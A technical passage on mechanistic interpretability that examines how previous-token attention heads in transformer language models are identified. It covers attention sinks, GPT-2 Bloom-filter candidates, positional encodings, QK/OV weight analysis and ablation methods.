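The reverse error is to overlook a real fixed-offset head because most of its attention goes to a sink. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) labels each head on each prompt by the overall shape of its attention matrix. The shape typical of a sink was the top label for 69% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2, and for 67% and 80% in two Qwen2.5 models. Head C from earlier, which gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the previous one, would probably receive this label, which would not record its diagonal.

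The sink label was also the most stable. Over 20 prompts, heads usually labeled as sinks kept that label 96% to 99% of the time, compared with 64% to 74% for heads with other usual labels. This stability doesn't rule out a fixed offset, because a head can have a sink on nearly every prompt and use the rest of its attention for something else.

A head's activity can depend on the kind of text it processes. A dormant head sends most of its attention to a sink token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that layer 16, head 20 of Llama 2 7B is more dormant on GitHub code than on Wikipedia articles. Tests on code alone could therefore miss what such a head does on prose.

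To find hidden heads, a researcher can compute the offset score on several kinds of text, both with and without the first token. If the score without the first token is high on all of them and the sink's share of attention stays constant, the head reads from a fixed offset apart from that constant share, like head C. If the sink's share depends on the tokens, as it may for head B, the head reads from one offset but only under certain conditions.

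Removing the start-of-text token may not help, because the attention sink can move to other tokens. In a one-layer toy model trained without a start token, delimiters and certain trigger tokens appeared to become sinks. Removing the token from a model trained with it could have a different effect, so the new attention patterns need checking.

### The Bloom-filter heads of GPT-2 small

The mislabelled head mentioned earlier, layer 3, head 0 of GPT-2 small, was a candidate Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. It never misses a member, but it sometimes accepts a non-member, more often as it fills up. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh looked for attention heads that test in this way whether a word has already appeared in a text.

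Balogh wrote 100 sets of three sentences. One sentence in each set repeated a word such as "doctor", one had no repeat, and one used a synonym such as "physician" for the second occurrence. The selectivity score divided a head's mean attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence by its mean attention from a unique word to a random earlier position. A head qualified if its selectivity was above 3, it gave the first occurrence more than 0.05 of its attention on average, and it missed fewer than 10% of repeats. Four heads qualified:

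| Head | Selectivity, written sentences | Selectivity, Wikipedia text | False positives with 5 and 180 different tokens | Rank as duplicate-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | 146 | 49.3 | 1.3%, 4.0% | 2 |
| Layer 0, head 5 | 74 | 53.8 | 0.0%, 0.7% | 1 |
| Layer 1, head 11 | 53 | 22.6 | 62.7%, 100% | 4 |
| Layer 3, head 0 | 51 | 15.4 | 100%, 100% | 50 |

To test whether the group was exceptional, Balogh drew 10,000 random groups of four heads. None had a mean selectivity as high as the candidates' mean of 79, which gave a p-value below 0.0001. This outcome was practically guaranteed. The candidates were the four heads with the highest selectivity, so no other group can have a higher mean. The number of possible groups is

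$$\binom{144}{4} = 17{,}178{,}876$$

and 10,000 random draws have only about a 0.06% chance of including the top one. The test would almost always give the same p-value for 144 random numbers.

Balogh's rank test is circular for the same reason. When the four chosen heads are the top four of 144, its exact one-sided p-value is 1 in 17,178,876, or about 0.00000006, whatever their scores. This is consistent with the reported value of less than 0.0000001. The effect size is inflated too, but it contains some information because the four heads differ from the others by 12.5 standard deviations, whereas choosing the top four of 144 normally distributed values would produce a difference of about 2.5.

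Selectivity drops from 51 for the fourth head to 2.7 for the fifth, and this gap is the real evidence that the top four heads are unusual. A valid permutation test would shuffle which earlier position counts as the first occurrence, recompute all 144 scores and choose the top four again each time. Choosing and testing heads on separate sentences would also work, as it does for intervals. The same applies to previous-token heads selected by offset score.

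Balogh tested the heads on new data, 761 Wikipedia passages with 35,998 repeated pairs. All four remained highly selective, while control heads averaged 0.6. But layer 3, head 0 also passed this check, and Balogh later withdrew its label. Testing on new texts helps rule out heads that were selected by chance, but it can't show which explanation is correct when more than one fits the score.

#### Why Balogh reclassified layer 3, head 0

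The reclassification came from an experiment on how false positives increase with the number of distinct tokens in a text. In the first version, texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, and the false-positive rate of layer 3, head 0 followed the curve for a Bloom filter with an R² of 0.99. Balogh then padded every text to 200 tokens, and the head's false-positive rate was 100% even with only five distinct tokens. Balogh concluded that text length had produced the original curve and called the head a general prefix-attention head, one that attends to earlier text whether or not that text contains the current token.

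The new experiment removes the evidence that this head works like a Bloom filter, but the head's new label has weak support. Ordinary comparison heads also had a 100% false-positive rate in every condition. Elsewhere in the paper, a false positive means that a head gives the earlier text more than 0.1 of its attention in total. If the same definition applies here, most heads would reach 100%, and any head with an attention sink in the earlier text certainly would.

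The length explanation is also doubtful. In a second control, Balogh kept the number of different tokens at 50 and varied the length from 55 to 200, and the head's false-positive rate stayed at 100%. Length could still explain the original curve if it affects the rate only below 55 tokens. But the fitted curve gives a rate of only about 69% at 50 different tokens, where the control found 100%. The two experiments may have differed in some other way as well.

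Other results suggest that the head responds to repetition. Its selectivity is 51, whereas a head that attended equally to all earlier tokens would have a selectivity of about 1. When Balogh replaced the repeated word with a very similar one, the head's attention fell to 53% of its level for an exact repeat, and for dissimilar words it fell to almost nothing. Researchers who inspected GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders labelled the same head a duplicate-token head because eight of its ten main features fit that role. However, it ranks only 50th on Balogh's duplicate-token test, and replacing its output with an average barely affects the model's predictions. The head seems partly sensitive to repetition, but how to label it remains unsettled.

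The remaining three heads have better support, but detecting repeats may not be all they do. Replacing the candidate heads' outputs with averages raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.3% on sentences with a repeat and by 13.0% on sentences without one. Balogh also reports that none of the three is among the 11 previous-token heads found in the same model. The looser diagonal rule described earlier finds 69 previous-token heads, so the overlap depends partly on how strict the test is.

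### Heads with several functions

Many heads follow several rules, although most confounds are framed as a question of which single rule a head follows. The Claude Haiku 3.5 head that attends between newlines, split years and split words is a clear example. Luger and colleagues took the token pairs with the strongest effect on its output, collected the head's query, key and output vectors for them, and projected each set onto a few dimensions. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. The researchers use such clusters to suggest hypotheses rather than to prove them, because the projection leaves out most dimensions.

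Designed inputs can also make one of a head's functions look like its only function. For another head, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text, where some of the head's strongest examples weren't about places and others had no odd one out. The 98% result is good evidence that the behaviour exists, but not that it is the head's main function.

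The sparse-autoencoder inspection of GPT-2 small suggests that most heads have several functions. For each of the 144 heads, the researchers listed the ten features that the head appeared to write most strongly and judged whether they were related. All ten were related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that over 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. They confirmed one case by showing that removing the output of layer 10, head 2 worsened predictions for both repeated numbers and web addresses.

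The estimate depends on how broadly the researchers define a task. They counted one head as having several functions because its features tracked unrelated subjects, but acknowledged that context tracking could plausibly count as its single function. Ten features can also miss a minor function, so the 14 heads, including layer 4, head 11, are only candidates for having a single function.

Counting a head's roles is less informative when the role definitions overlap. Pande and colleagues found a BERT head with eight of nine detailed roles. The previous word can be nearby, in the same sentence and grammatically related to the current word, so a head that attends to the previous word could be assigned several of these roles for that behavior alone.

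A head can attend mostly to the previous token and still have other functions. Layer 1, head 1 of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but it also has a mechanism for attending to punctuation, brackets and newlines. A researcher who saw only the 60% figure could not tell whether the other 40% was diffuse noise or followed a second rule. Comparing the head's attention on texts with and without punctuation would help, and an accurate label would mention both behaviours.

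### Random tokens and natural text

Sequences of random tokens without repeats remove grammar, meaningful word pieces, templates and repetition. A high, sharply peaked score on them is therefore strong evidence that a head's routing is positional. These sequences can't show how often content overrides the positional rule in normal use, because they rarely contain a split year or a bracket that needs closing, and never contain a coherent sentence. Training also included very little text of this kind, so the model's internal vectors and attention sinks may behave unusually.

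Tests on random tokens also miss induction heads that don't need an exact match. Luger and colleagues found one that matches sounds, so it attends from the second token of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". They found it using natural text, but needed further analysis to learn what it was matching.

Testing a head on both random tokens and natural text is more informative than using either alone. If the head scores high on both, it probably follows a positional rule that also operates in ordinary use. A high score only on random tokens suggests that the head follows a positional rule by default, but that content or an attention sink often overrides it in natural text. A high score only on natural text usually suggests a content-based rule, though a positional head might also depend on signals that earlier layers produce only for coherent text.

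Shuffled text can help identify which content-based rule a head follows. Shuffling whole words destroys most grammar but keeps the pieces of each word together, while shuffling tokens also separates the pieces. Suppose that, at the later pieces of split words, a head puts 0.70 of its attention on the previous token in natural text, 0.68 after the words are shuffled and 0.05 after the tokens are shuffled. The drop after token shuffling suggests that the head joins pieces of the same word.

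### Confounds and separating inputs

| Confound | Separating input | Outcome that supports a fixed offset of 1 | Outcome that supports another label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related words are usually adjacent | Related word three or more tokens away | Attention stays on the previous token | Attention follows the related word: syntactic head |
| Pieces of one word are adjacent | Ordinary word pairs and words of three or more tokens | Attention stays on the previous token in both | Attention skips to an earlier piece, or has no target in word pairs: subword joiner |
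| Preference for recent tokens | Long random sequences without repeats | Spike at offset 1 | Smooth slope over offsets: recency head |
| Template with a constant distance | Varying number of added words | Attention stays on the previous token | Attention follows the task's key word: content-based head |
| Repetition | Text without repeats | Score stays high | Score collapses: induction or duplicate-token head |
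| Attention sink | Several kinds of text, scored with and without the first token | Score without the first token is high and the sink's share is constant | Sink's share depends on the tokens: conditional head |
| Several functions | Random tokens and varied natural text | Score is high on all of them | Score depends on the text: label with stated conditions |

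## Evidence from weights and positional encodings

Tests on random tokens can show that position drives a head's attention pattern, but not how the head locates the previous token. That mechanism depends on the QK weights and the vectors they multiply, and it differs between positional encodings. A weight signature typical of previous-token heads in one model may therefore be missing in another.

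### Matching learned position vectors

In a model with learned absolute encodings, the first layer reads the sum of a token vector and a position vector, $x_i = t_i + p_i$. Write $M = W_Q^T W_K$ for the QK circuit. Ignoring normalisation, the score for a pair of positions has four terms:

$$x_i^T M x_j = p_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M t_j + t_i^T M p_j + t_i^T M t_j$$

Only the first term is the same for every text. The most direct way to build a previous-token head is to make that term much larger at $j = i-1$ than at any other visible position. An analyst can check for this by computing $p_i^T M p_j$ for every pair of positions, without running the model on any text.

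*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* runs a similar test on a two-layer attention-only model, using position vectors alone, token vectors alone, and both together. Layer 0, head 3 gives practically all its attention to the previous token when given only position vectors, and attends only to the start-of-text token when given only token vectors. With both, it splits its attention mainly between the previous token and the start-of-text token, and offsets 0 and 2 get about 0.07 each. Position vectors alone therefore identify the right offset but overstate how strongly the head attends to it, probably because the model rescales each vector before the head reads it, so adding a token vector shrinks the position vector's share.

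The gap is larger for another head in the same layer. When computed from position vectors alone, its attention is 0.59 on offset 2, 0.28 on offset 1 and 0.10 on offset 3. In normal operation, its attention looks more like a weighted average over the last five tokens.

The position term of layer 0, head 3 also has an exception, in that it doesn't make the second token attend to the first (position 0), although the head's average attention pattern looks normal there. An induction test on sequences of the form A B … A found a related failure. The model gave B an average probability of 0.055 when a start-of-text token came before the first A, but only 0.0000072 when that A was at position 0. The cause could be the head's position scores, its value vector at position 0, or the induction head. The model probably never learned to handle texts without a start token, so tests on such a model should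 include the token.

### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

GPT-2 small has 1,024 learned position vectors, which lie along a helix. If layer 4, head 11 worked by matching adjacent position vectors, it would depend on the differences between them. Averaging the vectors in groups of ten removes those differences within each group, yet the head's attention pattern stays nearly identical. Layer 2, head 2 and layer 3, head 3 also keep their patterns, and the model's predictions start to break down only when each group contains about 50 or 100 vectors.

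The heads must therefore get precise position information from somewhere else, and the causal mask can provide it. If an early head spreads its attention evenly, the first token makes up half of the head's average at position 2 and a fiftieth at position 50, so the head's output varies with position.

Feeding the model one token repeated 1,024 times isolates the position signal that builds up in this way. Subtracting the mean from the residual stream at a given layer leaves vectors that differ only by position and are almost the same whichever token is repeated. By layer 2 they form a helix that differs from the original but lies in nearly the same subspace. The attention pattern of layer 2, head 2 is badly damaged when these vectors are averaged in groups of ten just before it. The early heads therefore rely on fine position information, but not on the original vectors alone.

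The raw scores before the mask and softmax show how the early heads use this signal. In layer 2, head 2, scores near the reading position rise towards later positions, including future ones that the mask then removes. The current token is an exception and scores much lower than its neighbours, so the previous token has the highest score after masking.

Attention scores separate neighbouring positions better when they rise steadily with position than when they peak at the target. Suppose the position vectors turn by 0.1 radians per token around a circle. A query that points at the target position gives it a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.995, a gap of 0.005. If the query instead points along the circle's tangent at the target, the score rises by about 0.1 per token near the target. This gap is twenty times as large, so interference from token content is less likely to change the order of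 the scores.

The low score for the current token depends on content, because these heads attend less to any token that matches the current one. At the second word of "very very", the previous token also matches, so it gets a lower score too. This explains why immediate repeats disturb the pattern.

Layer 4, head 11 works differently. Its raw scores have a bright diagonal one place back and no dark diagonal at the current token. Averaging the accumulated position vectors just before this head has little effect, but preventing every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the head's pattern. This suggests that the head reads what earlier heads wrote. Six heads in layers 1 to 3 attend more to later positions but avoid the current token, and layer 4, head 11 appears to combine their rough signals into a precise one. It may do so by matching a trace of the previous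 token in its query with the key at that token, though the experiments don't identify what the earlier heads write. Such matching would also explain why the head does poorly on repeated tokens.

These comparisons use plots of attention patterns, without scores or uncertainty intervals. The averaging result is still convincing, because a head that needed distinct original position vectors could not keep a sharp diagonal while ten neighbouring positions shared one vector. The blocking experiment is weaker evidence, because it stops layers 0 to 3 from moving any information from those tokens to the next ones, not only information about position. Together, the experiments show that a head's attention can follow a fixed offset even if its own QK weights don't compute that offset from the model's position vectors.

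### Rotation by distance

RoPE rotates queries and keys in pairs of entries, and each pair has its own frequency. For one pair that turns by $g$ radians per token, the contribution to the score at offset $\delta = i-j$ is

$$s(\delta) = \|q\|\,\|k\|\cos(g\delta + \varphi)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle from the key to the query before rotation. If $\varphi = -g$, the score is highest at $\delta = 1$.

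Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove that a RoPE head can attend to the previous token by using the same query at every position and, as every key, that query rotated by one step. For any fixed text length, scaling up these vectors brings the previous token's weight as close to 1 as required. They also prove that a head with no positional encoding can't do this by itself. If a start token precedes two identical tokens, those two have equal keys and get equal attention, so the previous token gets less than half. This second proof doesn't cover heads that read position information written by earlier layers.

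The standard frequencies range from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. A pair at the low end gives offsets 0, 1 and 2 practically the same score. One at the high end separates them well, but its cosine soon comes back close to its maximum:

| Offset | One pair, $g = 1$ | Average of pairs with $g = 1$, 0.6 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.05 |
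| 45 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

A head that used only the fastest RoPE pair could hardly distinguish offset 1 from offset 45. Adding slower pairs lowers the false peaks but also reduces the contrast between neighbouring offsets. A RoPE previous-token head should therefore use several fairly high frequencies.

Barbero and colleagues found heads that read from a fixed offset in Google's Gemma 7B. On ten Shakespeare quotations, they measured the lengths of the query and key pairs at each frequency, because these lengths limit how much that frequency can contribute to the attention score. In every layer, most of the length was in the low frequencies. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for using high frequencies. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous token.

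Head 8 follows the theoretical construction only loosely. At seven positions in one text, the previous token's score was between 18% and 45% of the maximum possible for vectors of that length, compared with roughly 70% to 80% for the current token's score in head 5. Perfect alignment isn't necessary, though, because the previous token's score in head 8 exceeded the current token's by more than 10 at all seven positions, which gives the previous token over 20,000 times as much weight.

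High frequencies alone don't identify a positional head, because another Gemma head uses them to attend to the previous token only if it is an apostrophe. In "I'm", for example, it attends from "m" to the apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, using a low frequency whose contribution to the score hardly changes with distance. In one example, apostrophes in the right place scored about 7, the start token about 2 and everything else about 0 or less.

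Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, further qualify the link between frequency and position. They define a head as acting positionally on a text if shuffling the earlier tokens' keys leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if the scores move with the keys. They prove that only a head with uniform scores over earlier tokens can meet both definitions exactly. To measure the two behaviours, they swapped blocks of text within prompts containing 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red". In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, low frequencies were associated with symbolic behaviour, moderately high ones with positional behaviour, and the highest with nearly uniform attention.

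That last result seems to conflict with the findings for Gemma 7B, but part of the difference may arise because Urrutia and colleagues average attention over each block. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token completes a cycle in about six tokens, so averaging over a longer block would largely cancel out its peaks and troughs.

#### Why content has little influence

For a RoPE head to favour the same offset on every text, its queries and keys have to be nearly independent of the tokens. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They selected heads whose mean attention weight on one offset from 0 to 4 was at least 0.1 over 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens. Most of these heads kept more than half of that weight when the input was random tokens.

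In each model, a single direction accounted on average for more than 90% of the squared length of the selected heads' queries, their keys or both. The vectors' lengths also varied little. If both queries and keys are nearly constant, every pair of tokens has roughly the same score function:

$$s(\delta) = \sum_\ell A_\ell \cos(g_\ell \delta + \varphi_\ell)$$

The amplitudes $A_\ell$ and phases $\varphi_\ell$ then depend on the head, not on the text. As a check, Cheng and colleagues left some frequencies unrotated. Leaving the high frequencies unrotated reduced attention to the chosen offset the most, and leaving the low ones unrotated reduced it the least.

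The measurements show that at least one of the two sets of vectors, queries or keys, is nearly constant. If the keys are constant, the ranking of positions for a given query depends only on distance, although the token at the reading position may still shift the peak. If only the queries are constant, the content of earlier tokens can still change where the head attends.

The weights alone don't reveal this mechanism, because the near-constant vectors arise only when the weights and the residual stream combine. None of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the residual stream is close to having a single direction on its own. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, all token vectors lean towards a shared direction, which the weights pick out. In Qwen2.5, the main cause is a large bias, a constant vector that the model adds to every query or key. An analysis of $W_Q^T W_K$ would miss this bias, because the product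 doesn't include it.

### Biases added to the scores

ALiBi subtracts a slope $m$ from the score for each step back, so scores rise towards later positions, and the causal mask removes future positions. If the QK weights also give the current token a low score, the previous token gets the highest score. GPT-2 small's early heads work the same way, except that in ALiBi the architecture supplies the slope.

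The slope alone, however, is too gentle to make a head attend sharply to the previous token. If the current token gets no attention and content favours none of the earlier tokens, the previous token's share in a long text is $1 - e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the slope. The steepest standard slope for eight heads, $m = 1/2$, gives 39%, while a share of 90% would require $m = 2.3$. A sharp previous-token head in such a model must therefore also rely on its QK weights, which could, for example, match signals that earlier heads wrote. Its weights might then look like those of a head that matches content.

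### Rotational weights and their null

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested whether previous-token heads have a recognisable signature in $M$ across all three encodings. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $M_S$, which scores a pair of vectors the same when they swap roles, and an antisymmetric part $M_A$, whose score changes sign. Two measures describe how directional $M$ is:

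$$\text{dir} = \frac{\|M_A\|_F}{\|M\|_F} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{\sum_r |\text{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries, and the $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. Eigenvalues with an imaginary part indicate rotation. For a pure rotation by 90 degrees in two dimensions, both measures are 1. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) is asymmetric but does not rotate anything, so it has $\text{dir} = 0.29$ and $D = 0$.

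Random matrices are also strongly directional, so these values need a baseline. Li's null model keeps the singular values of $M$, which describe how strongly $M$ stretches vectors, and randomises the directions. For GPT-2 small, this gives $\text{dir} = 0.707$ and $D = 0.608$. A head with $D = 0.6$ therefore provides no evidence that training created the rotation.

For each model, Li took the five heads with the highest previous-token scores and ranked their $D$ among all the model's heads:

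| Model | Positional encoding | Median percentile of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE on 25% of entries | 89 |
| Pythia 1.4B | RoPE on 25% of entries | 85 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE on all entries | 79 |

The models separate perfectly by positional encoding, although with only seven models a permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.029. Only one model in the comparison uses ALiBi.

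With RoPE, these heads rank at high percentiles mainly because other heads lost the rotation that random weights start with. These heads have a $D$ of about 0.61, close to the random value, while the median head has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. The high percentiles therefore don't mean that these heads learned unusually strong rotation. A head that training had barely changed would rank just as high, even if it didn't attend to the previous token.

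The signature is also a poor way to find previous-token heads from weights alone. In a model with 384 heads, 77 are in the top fifth for $D$, and most of those may not be previous-token heads. Li recommends using the percentile to flag candidates in RoPE models, but the candidates would still need to be checked against attention patterns.

Li attributes the low values under learned absolute encodings to heads matching adjacent position vectors, which can work like content matching. That explanation doesn't fit layer 4, head 11 of GPT-2 small well, because the head keeps its pattern when neighbouring positions share a vector. The head is at the 22nd percentile, but matching signals from earlier heads could produce the same low value, so the measure can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

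#### Removing the directional part of RoPE

For a single frequency, the previous-token score has a cosine part and a sine part:

$$\cos(g(\delta - 1)) = \cos g \cos g\delta + \sin g \sin g\delta$$

The cosine part is the same for the previous and next tokens, so only the sine part distinguishes them. Li removed the sine part from one head at a time. With $g = 1$, this changes the scores at offsets 0, 1 and 2 from 0.54, 1 and 0.54 to 0.54, 0.29 and −0.22, so the peak moves from offset 1 to the current token. The effect is harder to predict in a real head with many frequencies. In layer 5, head 2 of Pythia 410M, removing the sine part flattened the peak at offset 1.

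Li then measured how much each removal raised the loss on an induction task. In all three RoPE models, the largest increase came from one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores:

| Model | Head | Induction loss before | Induction loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Layer 5, head 2 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Layer 1, head 11 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 14, head 26 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

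Li's abstract overstates these results by claiming that the ablation eliminates induction. Li identifies heads using repeated random tokens, and if the loss was measured on similar text, pure guessing would give a loss above 10. Removing the sine part from other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5 had almost no effect. Those heads may have backups, or induction may not depend on them.

In GPT-2 small, removing $M_A$ from layer 4, head 11 raised the induction loss by about 50%, even though the head's $D$ is low. Neither directionality measure predicted which of the model's heads depended on their antisymmetric part.

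#### When the signature appears in training

Li also followed Pythia 410M and 160M through 22 training checkpoints each. Every head started at the random baseline. In both models, the score of the head that became the previous-token head rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same interval, the share of its RoPE weights in the sine part rose from about the 4th percentile to the 90th or higher. At this checkpoint spacing, the signature and the behaviour appeared together.

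The weights did not predict which head would become the previous-token head. At step 512, the head already attended substantially to the previous token, but a screen based on this percentile would have ranked it near the bottom. The rest of the static profile developed later, as $D$ fell in most other heads over roughly the next 100-fold increase in training data.

### One pattern from different weights

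The clearest evidence that no signature is necessary comes from models that Li trained with one of them suppressed. The models had two layers and learned a task that required induction. Li compared unconstrained training with a penalty on $M_A$ and, for RoPE, a penalty on the sine part, using five random seeds each. Every version learned the task and formed strong previous-token heads:

| Encoding | Suppressed part | Delay in forming the circuit |
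|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | $M_A$ | 2.9 times as many steps |
| RoPE | $M_A$ | 1.7 times |
| RoPE | Sine part | 1.4 times |

Without its sine part, a RoPE head's score function is the same in both directions, so a peak at the previous token is matched by an equal peak at the next token. The causal mask hides the next token, so the head can still attend mainly to offset 1. Suppressing $M_A$, the antisymmetric part of $M$, under RoPE left the score function practically unchanged, because the rotations can still make the score depend on direction when $M$ is symmetric.

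Models with the same encoding can also learn different solutions. The unconstrained small models with learned absolute encodings used an antisymmetric form of matching, while the best previous-token heads in the three large pretrained models with that encoding have more symmetric profiles. The small models may differ from large ones in other ways, but they show that the absence of a signature doesn't rule out a previous-token head.

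Weights are more useful for explaining a head already identified from its attention patterns. If the head's queries and keys are nearly constant, content can hardly affect its scores, which explains why the diagonal persists on untested texts. This holds as long as the residual stream stays within the range the analyst measured. Position vectors, biases and signals from earlier heads can all produce the same diagonal, so the analysis has to include everything that enters the queries and keys.

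### What the OV weights copy

A head whose QK weights make it attend only to the previous token (offset 1) could still output the same vector whatever that token is. Li found no significant correlation in GPT-2 small between the directionality of a head's QK weights and a copying score computed from its OV weights.

For a first-layer head, an analyst can multiply every token's vector by $W_O W_V$ and check whether the results still distinguish the tokens. Elhage and colleagues used a narrower test that also includes the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token:

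$$C = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

The entry in row $b$ and column $a$ of $C$ is how much reading token $a$ directly raises the score for predicting $b$. Large values on the diagonal mean that reading a token makes the model more likely to predict that same token. The eigenvalues of $C$ summarise this, and are mostly positive in a copying head.

A previous-token head can fail this test and still transmit the token. At the position of "Lovelace", the head reads "Ada", but a second "Ada" is unlikely to come next. The head can write the identity of "Ada" in directions that later heads read and that barely affect the next-token scores. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that in GPT-2 small, the output weights of layer 4, head 11 overlap with the key weights of induction heads.

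The copy is also incomplete, because GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head's value vector has only 64, so a head discards most of the directions in the source vector. The OV weights show which directions survive, but not what information they contain on real text. In later layers, the source vector holds more than the token. The analyst then has to apply $W_O W_V$ to residual vectors recorded from real texts, so the evidence about copying no longer comes from weights alone.

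## Replacing or removing the head

A head's weights can show that it copies the previous token, but not that copying improves the model's predictions. To test this, researchers change the head while the model runs and measure the loss, the average prediction error per token. Removing the head's output shows whether the predictions depend on it. Researchers can also keep the head but overwrite its attention pattern with an exact shift, so that every position reads only from the one before it. If the loss does not rise, the predictions did not depend on the head's attention to other tokens.

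### The share of loss recovered

The exact shift is the ideal pattern of a previous-token head. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) writes it as a delta matrix, with ones just off the main diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first token still attends to itself. From the second position on, the replacement changes the head's output from a weighted average to a single term:

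$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \;\longrightarrow\; W_O W_V\, x_{i-1}$$

The value and output weights stay as they were, so only the routing changes. The result needs a scale, and the loss without the head supplies one:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{shift}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the original head, 3.10 with the head removed and 3.02 with the head replaced by the exact shift. Removing the head raises the loss by 0.10, and the shift recovers 0.08 of that, or 80%. The other 20% depends on something the shift discarded, such as attention to other tokens.

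The share can be negative or exceed 100%. A shift that raised the loss to 3.13 would score −30%, because the model would do better without the head. The share is also unstable when removing the head barely changes the loss. If the loss without the head were 3.002, a shift at 3.001 would recover 50% and one at 3.003 would recover −50%, and a different sample of texts could easily produce that difference. Resampling whole texts gives an interval for the share, as it does for offset scores.

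Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research ran this test on two-layer attention-only models, in a replication note published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Replacing the previous-token head's attention pattern with exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference from removing the head. For the induction head, a simple idealised pattern that attended to the first token and to exact matches recovered only about 65%, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%. The induction head's lower result shows that an idealised pattern doesn't automatically score well, which makes the 99% more convincing. However, the models were very small, and their heads may have fewer additional functions than those in larger models.

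A control with the wrong offset makes the test more specific. If a shift by two tokens recovers 75% and a shift by one recovers 80%, the head may only be supplying approximate information about recent text. A wrong attention pattern can also do more harm than removing the head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares removing induction heads with blocking only their usual attention to tokens that followed something similar to the current token. Blocking lowered performance about as much as removal, and sometimes more. A blocked head still has to distribute all its attention among the remaining tokens, so it probably copies information from the wrong ones.

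### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Removing a head, or ablating it, means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many texts, and resampling ablation with the head's output on another text.

A toy example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a later component uses a number that the head supplies, and the loss grows with the squared error in that number. Across texts, the number has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

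| Ablation | Substitute | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$ |
| Mean | 3 | $1^2 = 1$ |
| Resampling | The number from a random other text | $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ |

Only mean ablation isolates the effect of removing information about how this text differs from the average. Zero ablation adds 9 because it also removes a constant that later layers depend on. Resampling keeps that constant on average but supplies specific, wrong information, which doubles the error.

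The choice of ablation also changes the share recovered. If the loss of 3.10 came from zero ablation and mean ablation gives only 3.05, the same exact shift recovers 60% instead of 80%. Zero ablation therefore tends to overstate how well a replacement pattern works, because almost any pattern that restores the constant part of the output raises the share recovered. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose substituting the constant that gives the lowest loss, so that a badly chosen constant can't inflate a component's apparent importance. In the toy example, that constant is the mean.

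### Sinks and short value vectors

Overwriting the pattern with an exact shift changes both which positions the head attends to and how strongly. Head C, for example, gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token, 0.3 to the previous token and 0.2 to the rest. Suppose that, after multiplication by the output weights, the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the previous token's has length 10. The previous token then contributes a vector of length 3 and the first token one of length 0.05, so deleting the attention to the first token would barely change the output.

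The exact shift, however, redirects that attention to the previous token, whose contribution grows from 3 to 10. Later layers were trained with the smaller vector and may respond badly to the larger one, so the share recovered could be low even though the offset is right. A scaled shift avoids this by giving the previous token the head's average weight on it, 0.3, and every other token zero. Its rows don't sum to 1, but the missing attention went mostly to a token that contributes little.

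| Replacement pattern | Weight on the previous token | What the head loses |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its patterns on other texts | Its usual average | Any dependence on content |
| Scaled shift | Its usual average | Dependence on content and attention to other tokens |
| Exact shift | 1 | The same, plus its usual strength |

If head C's scaled shift recovers 95% of the loss and its exact shift recovers only 40%, the exact shift probably uses the right offset at the wrong strength. For a head that already gives the previous token 0.9 of its attention, the two shifts differ by only about 11% in the length of that token's contribution, so it matters much less which one is used.

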